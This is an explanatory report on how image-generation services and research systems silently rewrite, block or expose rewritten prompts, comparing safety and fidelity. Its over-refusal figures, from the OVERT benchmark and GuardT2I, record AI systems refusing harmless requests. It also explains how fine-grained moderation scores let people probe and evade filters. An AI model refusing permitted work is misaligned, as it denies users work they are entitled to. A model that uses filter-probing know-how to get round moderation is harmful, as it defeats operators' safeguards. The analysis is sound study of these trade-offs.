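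But the developer can get that benefit without silent repair. The app can send each prompt with `auto_fix` off. If the request fails, the app can tell the end user that the service rejected the wording and offer to try an altered version, then resend the prompt with `auto_fix` on. fal suggests something similar in its troubleshooting advice, which is to turn the setting on when prompts fail. The developer still can't read the repaired prompt, but does know which videos probably came from one and can label them. This requires a second request, but only for prompts that fail.

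fal doesn't use the same default everywhere. According to fal's *Veo3.1 Image To Video API*, `auto_fix` is off when the developer supplies a picture for Veo 3.1 to animate. fal gives no reason. One possibility is that the picture itself is often what breaks the rule, and rewriting the prompt can't fix a picture. Whatever the reason, a developer who leaves the defaults alone could see the same sentence repaired silently in one part of an app and rejected in another. It is safer to set `auto_fix` explicitly in every request.

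### Venice's header

Venice, another company that sells access to image models, leaves rewriting off unless the developer sets `enhance_prompt` to true. Venice then has a separate model add visual detail to the prompt, and returns the result in a response header. A header is a line of information that travels with a response but sits outside its main content. For Venice's example prompt, "a cabin in the woods", it might look like this (the rewrite is invented, and each `%20` stands for a space):

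```
x-venice-enhanced-prompt: A%20log%20cabin%20among%20tall%20pines%20at%20dusk
```

The response includes the header only if Venice applied a rewrite. If the rewriter fails or Venice skips it, the image model uses the original prompt.

With Venice, the developer only has to check whether the header exists to find out whether the prompt changed. With DALL·E 3, the developer had to compare `revised_prompt` with the original, because the API rewrote everything and so, in practice, always filled the field. Imagen's `prompt` field was less clear than either, since the text could be missing just because the original prompt had reached the 30-word limit.

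The header doesn't include the reason for a wording change, and when it is missing, developers can't tell whether the rewrite failed or was skipped. Developers who save only the picture lose the header. Venice presents the feature purely as a quality rewrite and doesn't mention removing names or unsafe content, so the header isn't a tested way of reporting safety edits.

If fal added a header that appeared only after a repair, developers could leave `auto_fix` on and still find out which prompts it had changed. Responses to acceptable prompts would stay the same, and existing apps could ignore the header without breaking.

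Venice charges an extra $0.04 for each rewrite it applies, but nothing for one that it skipped, that failed, or that led to a content violation. If a developer requests several variants of an image, they share one rewrite and one charge. Rewriting can add up to about 30 seconds, which is another reason to leave it off in an app that needs quick results.

Venice also documents how to rewrite a prompt once, then reuse the result with rewriting off and a fixed seed. Google left developers using Imagen to work out this method themselves.

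### Black Forest Labs' two switches

Black Forest Labs calls its quality rewriting "prompt upsampling" and turns it on by default for three of its FLUX.2 models. In Black Forest Labs' *Generate or edit an image with FLUX.2 [pro]*, which also covers the default for FLUX.2 [max], a developer sets `disable_pup` to true to generate a picture from the prompt exactly as written. In Black Forest Labs' *Generate or edit an image with FLUX.2 [FLEX] (recommended for editing)*, the developer instead sets `prompt_upsampling` to false. Someone who moves an app between FLUX.2 [pro] and FLUX.2 [FLEX] has to change both the setting's name and its value, or upsampling may come back on.

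Neither setting controls moderation, which has its own strictness setting for FLUX.2, from 0 to 5. Black Forest Labs checks the prompt before processing begins, apparently as the developer wrote it, so upsampling shouldn't cause a rejection at that stage. But upsampling could still add something that makes the finished image fail moderation.

When moderation blocks a prompt or a picture, the response includes a list of "Moderation Reasons", such as violence or self-harm. This list is more informative than the general message in fal's reference, and developers get it whether upsampling is on or off.

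Black Forest Labs' examples retrieve only a link to the finished picture, as does the FLUX.2 [flex] example from Cloudflare, which also sells access to the model. A developer who needs to know the exact prompt should therefore turn upsampling off and expand the prompt in the app's own code if it needs more detail.

The second version of Black Forest Labs' virtual try-on tool, which shows a person wearing a chosen garment, changes prompts more drastically. It generates its own instruction from pictures of the person and the garment, and uses the developer's prompt only as a fallback. This is less troubling than it would be in an ordinary image generator, because the two pictures already define most of the task. But a developer's instruction to "leave the jacket unbuttoned" may not reach the model.

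The settings compare as follows:

| Service and setting | Rewriting by default | Can the developer disable it? | Is the rewrite returned? | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fal, Veo 3.1 from text: `auto_fix` | On | Yes | No | Repair prompts that fail a policy or other check |
| fal, Veo 3.1 from a picture: `auto_fix` | Off | Yes | No | The same |
| fal, Veo 2: `enhance_prompt` | On | Yes | No | Enhance the generated video |
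| Venice: `enhance_prompt` | Off | Yes | Yes, in a header | Add visual detail |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX.2 [pro] and [max]: `disable_pup` | On | Yes | Not in its examples | Upsample the prompt |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX.2 [flex]: `prompt_upsampling` | On | Yes | Not in its examples | Expand short prompts |

Every service in the table lets developers turn rewriting off, so offering that option isn't technically difficult. Far fewer let them read the rewritten prompt. Developers can't see the output of `auto_fix`, the only setting meant to enforce content rules.

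Developers can also lose a control when they use a model through a gateway, a service that gives them one interface to many companies' models. *Google Vertex AI API*, published by the gateway ZenMux, lists `enhance_prompt` as available for FLUX, Hunyuan and Alibaba's Wan models but not for Imagen, although Google offered that setting. It also says that "some models" return rewritten text in a `prompt` field, but doesn't name them. A developer who gets no rewritten text can't tell whether the model used the original prompt or the gateway had no rewrite to pass on.

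### Running the model yourself

Developers can avoid a host's rewriting by running an open-weight model themselves, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The model then receives whatever text the developer's program sends it. If there is a rewriter, the developer chose it, wrote or accepted its instructions, and can log every change.

FLUX.2 also makes prompt rewriting, or upsampling, optional. Hugging Face's *Diffusers documentation*, the manual for a widely used image-generation library, says that developers request upsampling by setting `caption_upsample_temperature`. Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses words, and the recommended value of 0.15 is low, so repeated rewrites of a prompt should be fairly similar. The hosted [pro], [max] and [flex] models upsample prompts unless the developer turns this off.

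It sometimes makes sense to keep a rewriter. The model that Zeng and colleagues trained on long captions performed badly on short prompts until a language model expanded them, and some open models are designed for long, structured descriptions that few people would write by hand. But running a rewriter locally takes memory and time, on top of an image model that Hugging Face warns can be demanding to run on consumer hardware.

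Safety work is the larger burden. A host such as Black Forest Labs checks the prompt and the finished picture, sorts violations into categories and adjusts its filters as people find ways round them. A developer who downloads the model has to do whatever part of this work the product needs. The card app might need a prompt filter, an image classifier, a rule about real people and someone to handle complaints when these safeguards fail. Removing names with a rewriter wouldn't be enough, because OpenAI's early tests of DALL·E 3 suggest that an image model can draw a recognisable person from a description alone.

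In return, the developer can decide what happens when a request breaks a rule. The card app could keep its quality rewriter and send prompts that name real people to a separate step. That step could ask the end user to approve replacing "Serena Williams" with "a professional tennis player" before generating anything.

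## OpenAI's GPT Image models: explicit blocks and an optional rewriting route

Developers can use the GPT Image models, the successors to DALL·E 3, through two routes in OpenAI's API. They can go through a language model that rewrites the prompt, in which case the API returns the new text. They can also send a prompt straight to the image model, and OpenAI documents no rewriting on this route. Either route can return an error when a request breaks a content rule.

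The newest models are GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst, for detailed work, and the faster GPT-Image-2.6 Flare. OpenAI launched both on 4 November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *ChatGPT Can Now Create Animated GIFs And Retain Reference Images* (2026). OpenAI scheduled GPT-Image-1.5 to shut down on 1 December 2026 and GPT-Image-2 on 10 February 2027, and named the 2.6 models as the replacements for both.

### Two routes to a picture

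The simpler route is the Image API. The developer names an image model, sends a prompt and gets an image back. OpenAI recommends this route for making or editing a single image.

The other route is the Responses API, OpenAI's general interface to its language models. The developer specifies a language model, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and an image model for it to use as a tool. OpenAI calls the language model the mainline model. It determines from the conversation whether to make a picture and, if so, passes a prompt to the image model. The developer pays for the mainline model's tokens as well as the picture.

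This arrangement makes some rewriting hard to avoid. In OpenAI's sample conversation, the second message is "Now make it look realistic", so the mainline model has to use the first message to work out what "it" refers to.

The first message in that conversation is also OpenAI's example of a rewritten prompt: "Generate an image of gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The API returns three sentences in the `revised_prompt` field:

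- The first keeps the cat, the otter and the hug, and drops the words "Generate an image of".
- The second specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf.
- The third makes both animals "cute and friendly" and the style "warm, heartwarming".

The second sentence settles an ambiguity, since the cat could also be using the scarf to hug the otter. The mainline model's reading is probably right, and a developer who meant something else can see what went wrong. The third sentence is a quality rewrite with no basis in the request. It suits a children's card but not a field guide. At 26 words, the revision is still much shorter than the 86-word prompt that DALL·E 3's rewriter produced from a six-word request for the Seattle skyline.

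OpenAI says the revision is for "improved performance" and doesn't mention removing names or unsafe content. The mainline model might still soften a request without being told to, but a developer could check for that in `revised_prompt`.

OpenAI lists no setting that turns the revision off. The tool's options cover things like size, file format and whether to generate or edit. In *Disable GPT-Image-1 default prompt rewrite*, a developer who wanted full control of the final prompt asked for a `disable_prompt_rewrite` switch, but didn't specify which route they were using. A developer on the Responses API can ask the mainline model to pass the prompt on word for word, then check whether it did. DALL·E 3's users had the same unreliable workaround, but developers can now also switch to the Image API.

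End users of OpenAI's apps may have to search for the rewritten text. According to a contributor to *Collection of GPT-image-generator 2.0 issues*, it may be in ChatGPT's session history or reasoning output, and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may save it in a local folder.

### Does the Image API rewrite prompts too?

OpenAI's API reference, *Images*, states that the Image API returns `revised_prompt`, the field containing the rewritten prompt, only for "models that support prompt revision" and not for GPT Image models.

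The lack of a revised prompt in the response suggests that these models don't revise prompts, but the response would look the same if a hidden rewriter had changed the developer's words. OpenAI doesn't state that the image model receives the exact prompt the developer wrote.

In *Gpt-image-1.5 Images API returns text output tokens*, a developer sent a 48-token prompt and got a usage record listing 272 image tokens and 209 text output tokens, which hints at hidden text. The previous model had reported only image tokens. OpenAI's published figure for a low-quality square image was also 272 tokens, so the text tokens seem to be in addition to those for the usual image.

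Text of that length would be about 150 words, which is plausible for a rewritten prompt, but it could also have been a plan for the picture or some other reasoning. OpenAI's API reference now includes a count of text output tokens but no explanation of what the text is for.

OpenAI is more open about planning in its newest models. The `complexity` setting controls how much GPT-Image-2.6 plans before it draws. Developers can set it to low, medium or high (the default), but they can't turn planning off. The *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* compares the three levels on one prompt, for a paper-cut illustration of a football team celebrating a championship in a packed stadium. The images include details that the prompt didn't ask for. The trophy has a crown at the low level and a laurel wreath at medium. A large banner hangs in front of the team at both of these levels, but is in the stands at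 high.

Planning therefore fills in missing details, much as a quality rewrite does. OpenAI warns that higher complexity can introduce unwanted changes, and suggests starting at the low level for small edits. It also says that images may look much the same at every level if the prompt already specifies the layout, text and style. Developers can't read the plan, because GPT-Image-2.6 doesn't support `reasoning.summary`, the setting that makes OpenAI's text models return a summary of their reasoning.

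The two routes compare as follows:

| | Image API | Responses API |
|---|---|---|
| Does a language model rewrite the prompt first? | Not documented | Yes, automatically |
| Does the API return the rewritten prompt? | No | Yes, in `revised_prompt` |
| Is there a setting to turn rewriting off? | No | No |

A developer who wants extra detail without surprises can combine the routes. The app asks a language model to expand the end user's request, checks or edits the result, and sends it to the Image API. The image model may still add details that the prompt didn't request, such as a laurel wreath.

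### The moderation setting

OpenAI filters all prompts and images, and developers can adjust how strictly with the `moderation` parameter. The default, `auto`, applies standard filtering that aims to limit some content unsuitable for younger people. The other value, `low`, is less restrictive. Neither value turns filtering off, and OpenAI doesn't list which categories `low` relaxes.

The `moderation` setting is separate from prompt rewriting. A developer can use the Image API with the default filter, or accept the mainline model's prompt revisions and ask for lighter filtering. *Discrepancy between Chat and Responses API Image Generation tool output* describes the second combination, in a tool that turned photos of clothes into product shots with `moderation` set to `low`.

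### A rejected poster

When a filter blocks a request, the API returns an error with the code `moderation_blocked`. OpenAI's sample code handles this error for a prompt asking for a poster that humiliates a coworker with insulting captions. The relevant part of OpenAI's sample error looks like this:

```json
"code": "moderation_blocked",
"moderation_details": {
  "moderation_stage": "input",
  "categories": ["harassment"]
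}
```

The stage is `input` if the block came from the prompt or an uploaded image, `output` if it came from the generated image or a later check, and occasionally `unknown`. The details are optional, so an app has to work without them.

When a request is blocked, OpenAI's sample code first checks whether the category is harassment. If it is, the code suggests removing abusive or targeting language and focusing on neutral visual details. For any other category, it suggests revising the prompt or uploaded pictures after an input block, and changing the prompt and generating again after an output block. If the details are missing, the code's hint explains only that the request didn't meet safety requirements. The code also logs the request ID and error details for the developer. OpenAI advises against automatically resending a blocked request unchanged.

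Suppose a rewriter had instead turned the prompt into "a cheerful office poster with friendly captions" (an invented example). The developer would have learned different things:

| What the developer can find out | Explicit block | Rewrite with the text returned | Rewrite with the text hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a content rule applied | Yes | Only by inference | No |
| The broad reason | Yes, if the details are included | Only by inference | No |
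| Which words caused it | No | Often, by comparing the prompts | No |

Blocking this request is better than rewriting it, because a friendly poster is no use to someone who wants to insult a coworker, and an app that delivered one would look broken. The developer needs only a coarse category for the block here, since "humiliating" and "insulting" are obvious candidates for the words that caused it. A coarse category is less helpful when nothing in the prompt looks wrong.

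### How much an error should reveal

OpenAI says the error details are coarse and don't expose the filter's internal labels or scores. It doesn't say why, but the likely reason is that precise feedback helps people get around a filter.

If a filter blocks any prompt scoring above 0.8, someone who changes one word and sees the score fall from 0.95 to 0.85 knows to keep going in that direction. If the API reports only that it blocked both prompts, the person can't tell that the second came closer to passing. A detailed label would also help that person by identifying the rule to work around.

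The same vagueness makes false blocks hard to fix. In the forum thread *API Issue*, a developer asked GPT-Image-2 for six pictures of an aerobics show with presenters in gothic make-up and leotards. The prompt specified that the scene was non-sexual, and the developer had set moderation to `low`. The API returned only an error with the stage `output` and the category `sexual`. The leotards, a pose or the presenters' apparent age could have caused the block, or the filter could have been wrong. The developer had a language model reword the prompt and got the same error, but reported that ChatGPT made the picture from the original text.

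Another developer in the thread reported refusals for ordinary scenes, such as a woman getting ready for a party. A third, who used only the API, hadn't had the problem. The thread can't establish how often false blocks happen. In the aerobics case, the error didn't indicate how many of the six pictures had failed. Google's Imagen handled this better, by returning the pictures that passed and, on request, a reason for the missing ones.

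OpenAI could add useful detail without publishing scores, by reporting which pictures in a batch failed or by using narrower categories that separate nudity from revealing clothes. Google disclosed more than OpenAI does, giving Imagen's developers more specific error codes and, on request, category scores.

OpenAI also has some reason to tell developers more than end users. It may require an organisation to verify its identity before using these models, and it recommends that apps attach a hashed identifier for each end user. Both should make it easier to trace someone who keeps testing the filter. A determined attacker could still sign up as a developer, so verification supports giving developers narrower labels more than it supports giving them exact scores.

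### Public figures and living artists

OpenAI's example categories are harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. None of them clearly covers a famous face or an artist's style, the two things that DALL·E 3's safety rewrites most often targeted. OpenAI has since changed its rules on the first:

| | DALL·E 3 (2023) | GPT-4o image generation (2025) | ChatGPT Images 2.5 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
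| Public figures | Refuse, or rewrite the name | Allow adults, within other content rules | Block deepfakes and other harmful depictions |
| A living artist's style | Refuse | Refuse | Not mentioned |
| Rewriting listed as a safeguard | Yes | No | No |

The main change came in March 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator and stopped blocking images of adult public figures simply because they were famous. It let them opt out of being depicted. It still blocked harmful uses, such as sexual or hateful images, and photorealistic images of public figures who were minors. Joanne Jang, who then led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, described the launch in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* as a move away from blanket refusals in sensitive areas and towards preventing real-world harm.

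Under the 2025 rules, a request for a picture of Serena Williams having coffee in the style of Takashi Murakami would fail because Murakami is alive. Without his name, the request should produce a picture of Williams, unless she had opted out. DALL·E 3's rewriter would have replaced her with an anonymous tennis player.

It's less clear what would happen to a prompt naming Murakami now. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 doesn't mention artists' styles. The refusal may still apply, because the card says the safeguards build on those of earlier models and doesn't list every rule. OpenAI has also published a card for Images 2.6 on its *Deployment safety* page.

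### What replaced rewriting as a safeguard

For GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI relied on refusals by the chat model and on blocking prompts and finished pictures. With blocking alone, the system avoided unsafe results in 95.5% of tests and avoided over-refusal in 94.1%. When the chat model could also refuse, the system avoided unsafe results slightly more often (97.1%) but avoided over-refusal much less often (85.6%).

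Images 2.5 also relies on refusals and blocking. OpenAI tested it with prompts written to produce forbidden pictures:

| Result for GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | All categories | Sexual | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system produced a safe picture | 77.0% | 10.4% | 90.4% |
| The system blocked the request or picture | 21.9% | 89.1% | 9.2% |
| An unsafe picture got through | 1.09% | 0.52% | 0.35% |

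These prompts were deliberately difficult, so failure rates in ordinary use should be lower. OpenAI gives no matching figure for how often the system blocks harmless requests, which the developer with the aerobics show would want to know.

The 77.0% figure is the hardest to interpret, because OpenAI had designed these prompts to produce a forbidden picture and they produced a safe one. Some of the prompts may not have worked as intended. In other cases, a model may have left out the forbidden part and drawn the rest. The developer would then receive an ordinary success response and a toned-down picture, much as they would after a safety rewrite. On the Image API, there would be no `revised_prompt` to check. OpenAI could separate the two explanations by comparing each safe picture with its prompt and counting how many left out something the prompt had asked for.

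## Tests of rewriting as a safety method

OpenAI replaced rewriting with refusals and blocks without publishing a direct comparison of the two. It ran several safeguards at once in its public-figure tests of DALL·E 3, so the results don't show how much rewriting contributed. Academic researchers have produced the best evidence on how much protection would be lost by turning rewriting off. They built their own rewriters, attached them to open-weight image models, and counted the unsafe images generated with and without rewriting.

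Most of these experiments use versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight models. Many of the prompts come from I2P, a collection of about 4,700 real user prompts that tend to produce sexual, violent or otherwise inappropriate pictures. Automatic classifiers flag the unsafe results, usually NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for inappropriate content more broadly. Figures from different studies aren't comparable, because even with no safeguard, the share of unsafe pictures from I2P prompts ranges from 27% to 49%, depending on the model version, the choice of prompts and the setup.

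### Matching the rewrite to the risk

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation*, describe a system called VALOR. "Value-aligned" means that it enforces social norms as well as the usual bans on sexual and violent content. It works in five steps:

1. VALOR checks the prompt for more than 150 blocked words, for similarity in meaning to a list of unsafe phrases, and for an inappropriate act in a sensitive place, such as pole dancing in a parliament. A prompt that passes all three checks goes to the image model unchanged.
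2. If a check flags the prompt, VALOR analyses its grammar to see whether it forbids the unsafe thing. Image models handle negation badly, so "naked running is forbidden" may produce naked runners.
3. VALOR chooses one of three instructions for a language model. For ordinary unsafe content, the instruction is to remove it and use neutral language or fantasy metaphors. For a breach of social norms, it is to suggest a different setting or different behaviour. For a prohibition, it is to describe a warning sign.
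4. The language model rewrites the prompt, and VALOR uses the result only if it passes another safety check.
5. The image model draws the picture and a classifier examines it. If the picture fails, VALOR adds a phrase such as "in artistic illustration style" to the prompt and draws again.

The published pseudocode is less strict than this description. It omits the check on the rewritten prompt and returns the second image regardless of the classifier's result.

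The word list is also crude. It includes "baby", "knife", "recipes" and "tutorial", so an end user who asked the greeting-card app for a card to welcome a new baby would trigger a rewrite.

VALOR raised the share of safe pictures from 83.2% to 99.6% on prompts from the web forum 4chan, and from 67.9% to 92.7% on the sexual prompts in I2P. Another table in the same paper lists 100.0% for VALOR on those I2P prompts, with the other methods' figures unchanged. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a later model whose developers had filtered its training data, reached 91.3% without any rewriting, only slightly below VALOR's 92.7%.

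Zhao and colleagues measured fidelity with the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches a text. For ordinary photo captions, the score was the same with and without VALOR. For the sexual prompts, it rose from 26.70 to 27.69 with VALOR, which is odd because VALOR removes part of the request. They define the score without specifying whether the text was the original prompt or the rewritten one. If it was the rewritten one, the score doesn't measure how well the picture matches the user's request.

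A further experiment shows why it matters to detect risk before rewriting. On 412 prompts about social norms, VALOR missed 11.2% of the prompts it should have caught and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the acceptable ones. Rewriting every prompt without detection eliminated the misses but altered all the acceptable prompts.

Zhao and colleagues compared VALOR with methods that retrain or steer the image model, but not with refusal or a filter that blocks. Automatic classifiers made all the safety judgements. VALOR keeps a report containing each original prompt, the rewritten prompt, the picture and the verdict, so an operator could see what changed. The researchers don't describe any notice to the end user. They list honesty among their aims, but by that they mean the picture should stay faithful to what the user intended.

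### Looking at the picture before changing the prompt

VALOR decides whether to rewrite a prompt before an image is generated. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* that a rewriter that checks only the text may pass a harmless-looking prompt that produces a harmful image, or edit a prompt whose image was already fine.

Their system therefore first draws a picture from the original prompt. A vision-language model then examines the prompt and the picture, and either answers "keep", which ends the process, or writes a new prompt for another attempt. The system allows up to three rounds, so it may draw four pictures to deliver one.

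The researchers trained the model on examples from GPT-4.1, then with rewards:

reward = improvement in the picture's score + bonus for answering "keep"

The picture's score combines safety with how well it matches the original prompt. Answering "keep" changes nothing, so the model earns only the bonus. It should therefore learn to rewrite only when rewriting is likely to raise the score by more than the bonus.

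Jeon and colleagues compared their system with POSI, an earlier rewriter that sees only text. They used 300 I2P prompts and Stable Diffusion 1.4:

| System | Unsafe pictures, by Q16 and NudeNet | Unsafe pictures, by a different classifier | Match to the original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 49% | 25% | – |
| POSI (text only) | 24% | 13% | 0.230 |
| Image feedback, one round | 18% | 14% | 0.233 |
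| Image feedback, up to three rounds | 13% | 11% | 0.212 |

According to a classifier that played no part in training, three rounds of image feedback beat the text-only rewriter by just two percentage points, and a single round did slightly worse. The extra rounds also reduced the match to the original prompt. Image feedback looks very useful by the first measure, but that measure relies partly on Q16, which also supplied the safety score during training.

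The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the picture, because the two rewriters also differ in their training data and underlying models. Training the same model with and without access to the pictures would test this more directly.

The "keep" option worked poorly in the smaller of the two models tested. That model kept only 7.9% of the first pictures, although the classifiers had found nothing wrong with about half of them, so it rewrote many prompts that had already produced acceptable pictures. The larger model, with about twice as many parameters, kept 36.8% in the first round, and its pictures matched the original prompts better. After three rounds, 16% of its pictures were unsafe.

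This study did not compare rewriting with refusal, and no human judged the pictures. The system returns only the final picture, without a notice that the prompt changed. If it runs out of rounds, it returns the last picture even if that picture is unsafe.

### The smallest change that makes a prompt safe

A safety rewrite has to change the pictures by some minimum amount. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) works out that minimum using a quantity called total variation.

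Suppose a prompt asks for a medieval battle, and the image model draws it 100 times. Two possible rewrites both reduce the number of gory pictures from 40 to 10 (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of picture | Original prompt | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gory battle | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Bloodless battle | 50 | 80 | 0 |
| Sunny meadow | 10 | 10 | 90 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two systems give to any set of pictures. For a table like this one, it is half the sum of the row differences, divided by the number of pictures. That gives (30 + 30 + 0) / 2 = 30 out of 100, or 0.30, for rewrite A and (30 + 50 + 80) / 2 = 80 out of 100, or 0.80, for rewrite B. Informally, total variation is the share of pictures that has to change from one kind to another.

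The theorem is:

unsafe share after ≥ unsafe share before − total variation

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of pictures. The unsafe pictures are one such set, so rewriting a prompt can't lower the unsafe share by more than the total variation between the pictures produced before and after. Lowering the share from 0.40 to 0.10 therefore requires a total variation of at least 0.30. Rewrite A changes the pictures by exactly that amount, while rewrite B is equally safe but changes them more. A prompt that is already safe enough needs no change.

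The theorem doesn't favour rewriting over blocking. A perfect filter that replaced the 40 gory pictures with errors would leave no unsafe pictures and have a total variation of 0.40, which is also the minimum for that result. The developer would get 40 errors from the filter, compared with 30 altered pictures from rewrite A.

#### How SPOT searches for a rewrite

SPOT tries to approximate rewrite A. A language model proposes 16 rewordings at a time and estimates the risk of each, from 0 to 1. SPOT then picks the prompt with the lowest cost:

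cost = distance from the original + 20 × (risk above 0.05)

The distance measures how far apart the two prompts are in meaning, according to a separate language model. Here is how the choice might go for the battle prompt, again with invented numbers:

| Candidate | Distance | Risk | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0 | 0.80 | 15.0 |
| Light edit | 0.2 | 0.15 | 2.2 |
| Heavier edit | 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.6 |

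SPOT would choose the heavier edit. The original prompt is always among the candidates, so if its risk is 0.05 or lower, its cost is zero and SPOT leaves it unchanged.

Next, the image model generates a picture from the chosen prompt, and a vision-language model checks the picture against the same 0.05 limit. If the picture fails, SPOT repeats the whole process. It found an acceptable picture for 96.4% of prompts. For the other 3.6%, it returned the last attempt, although a provider could easily return an error instead.

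A provider can raise the limit to allow more borderline content. In principle, it could also let developers adjust the limit, which would give them finer control than an off switch.

#### How close the new wording is

SPOT's rewrites can differ from the request much more than the theory suggests. The language model's instructions require every scene to be bright, cheerful and suitable for very young children, and prioritize this over the original atmosphere. The picture judge must reject any picture that isn't clearly safe for toddlers.

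In one example, the original prompt described xenophobic graffiti on a wall in a multicultural neighbourhood. After an attack had garbled the wording, SPOT rewrote it to describe a mural celebrating diversity and unity. The new prompt is safe, but it describes the opposite of the original and is useless to someone making a poster against racism. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that preserving meaning may conflict with safety when the unsafe content is central to the request.

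SPOT's language model lists each piece of text to replace, along with its replacement. Developers using DALL·E 3 never had such a list. SPOT uses the list internally and returns the final prompt with the picture. Lee and colleagues don't propose showing the edits to anyone, but a provider could pass the list to the developer with little extra work.

### Rewriting compared with blocking

Lee and colleagues ran the other rewriters alongside two systems, LatentGuard and GuardT2I, that block risky prompts. This makes their study the most useful of the group for judging an off switch. They tested all of them with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on three collections of risky prompts, and separately on 3,000 everyday photo captions:

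| System | Response to a risky prompt | Unsafe: CoProV2 | Unsafe: I2P | Unsafe: Unsafe Diffusion | Everyday captions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | None | 51% | 36% | 52% | None |
| LatentGuard | Block | 6% | 16% | 10% | 13.5% blocked |
| GuardT2I | Block | 7% | 9% | 11% | 32.9% blocked |
| POSI | Rewrite | 16% | 15% | 19% | 74.1% rewritten |
| VALOR | Rewrite | 16% | 18% | 18% | 7.6% rewritten |
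| Iterative refinement | Rewrite | 8% | 8% | 9% | 45.1% rewritten |
| SPOT | Rewrite | 4% | 6% | 4% | 2.3% rewritten |

SPOT has the best results in every column, but its designers ran the test and used CoProV2 to choose its settings. Q16 and NudeNet again classified the images.

POSI is the closest of these systems to DALL·E 3's rewriter, since it changes the text without analyzing an image. On I2P, it cut the share of unsafe images from 36% to 15%, so removing it without a replacement would lose a lot of protection. It also rewrote about three-quarters of the harmless captions.

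Replacing a rewriter with a filter reduces safety much less. Switching from SPOT to GuardT2I would raise the share of unsafe pictures on I2P from 6% to 9%, and switching from POSI to GuardT2I would lower it. The drawback is over-refusal, since GuardT2I blocked nearly a third of the everyday captions.

A weak filter is a poor replacement for rewriting. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested the standard Stable Diffusion filter, which checks only the finished picture. It reduced the share of unsafe pictures on the I2P benchmark from 27% to 21%. The share fell from 23% to 8% for sexual prompts, but only from 32% to 28% for violent ones.

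SPOT's own picture judge would be a far stricter filter. Lee and colleagues applied it to pictures from 1,000 risky prompts that they hadn't rewritten, and only 4.4% passed. It would have blocked the rest, including many that Q16 and NudeNet would probably have accepted. Much of the benefit of rewriting in SPOT is therefore that users get a usable picture instead of an error. That is useful, but a developer who prefers the error could turn off rewriting without losing safety, as long as the judge stayed on.

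The 2.3% figure for SPOT is also less reassuring than it looks, because it comes from everyday captions, which are easy to recognise as harmless. Prompts for a horror film poster or a war memorial would be a harder test, particularly for a rewriter instructed to make everything cheerful.

SPOT remained effective against four methods of disguising a risky prompt, with the share of unsafe pictures rising from 4% to at most 6%. But *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found rewriting much less effective against some indirect forms of unsafe content.

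### Harmless prompts that look dangerous

A benchmark of harder harmless prompts, *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), already existed. It has 4,600 prompts that image generators are likely to refuse, across nine categories that include privacy, copyright, violence and sexual content. One asks for a stage production of Macbeth with a bloody dagger, and another for a school nurse handing out leaflets on safe sex. The benchmark also has 1,785 harmful prompts, so that a system can't score well by accepting everything.

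A language model wrote the prompts and removed any that seemed harmful. In every category, people checking a sample agreed with more than 92% of its "harmless" labels. The researchers then kept only prompts that another AI model sometimes refused, so the refusal rates below are much higher than a developer would see in ordinary use. They come from a subset of 1,800 harmless prompts, or 900 for ChatGPT:

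| Service | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused or drawn safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 76.3% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 [pro], strictest setting | 35.9% | 54.6% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 48.6% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the API | 18.5% | 57.2% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 3.0% | 19.5% |

Safer services generally refused more harmless prompts, but DALL·E 3's API was safer than FLUX1.1 [pro] and refused about half as many. Some refusals also had little to do with danger. In the illegal activities category, ChatGPT refused 74% of the harmless prompts and 67% of the harmful ones.

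#### Rewriting to avoid a refusal

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether rewriting could rescue harmless prompts, as fal's `auto_fix` does for Veo. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash make prompts in two categories safer while keeping as much of the meaning as possible. Human judges found that the meaning survived in 66.2% of the rewrites about sexual content but only 44.0% of those about illegal activities.

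The rewriter mainly either added a safe context, such as an educational purpose, which generally preserved the prompt's meaning, or replaced sensitive words with neutral ones, which often changed it.

Refusals fell in all six tests, sometimes dramatically. But a picture helps the user only if it still shows what they asked for. Multiplying the share of prompts that produced a picture by the share of rewrites that kept their meaning gives a rough estimate of how many users would have got one:

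| Category and service | Pictures without rewriting | Pictures with rewriting | Estimated pictures that kept the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, Imagen 3 | 32% | 50% | 33% |
| Sexual content, ChatGPT | 64% | 93% | 62% |
| Sexual content, FLUX1.1 [pro] | 38% | 58% | 38% |
| Illegal activities, Imagen 3 | 52% | 98% | 43% |
| Illegal activities, ChatGPT | 26% | 97% | 43% |
| Illegal activities, FLUX1.1 [pro] | 28% | 54% | 24% |

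Rewriting clearly increased the number of faithful pictures only for ChatGPT on illegal activities. In the other five cases, it produced more pictures but about the same number of faithful ones, or fewer. The estimate assumes that the services refused faithful and unfaithful rewrites equally often. They probably refused faithful ones more often, since those kept more of the sensitive words, so the true numbers of faithful pictures may be lower.

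This is a strong argument against silent repair. ChatGPT returned a picture for 97 in 100 prompts about illegal activities. By this estimate, about 54 of those pictures would not show what the user had asked for, and the app would have received an ordinary success response for each.

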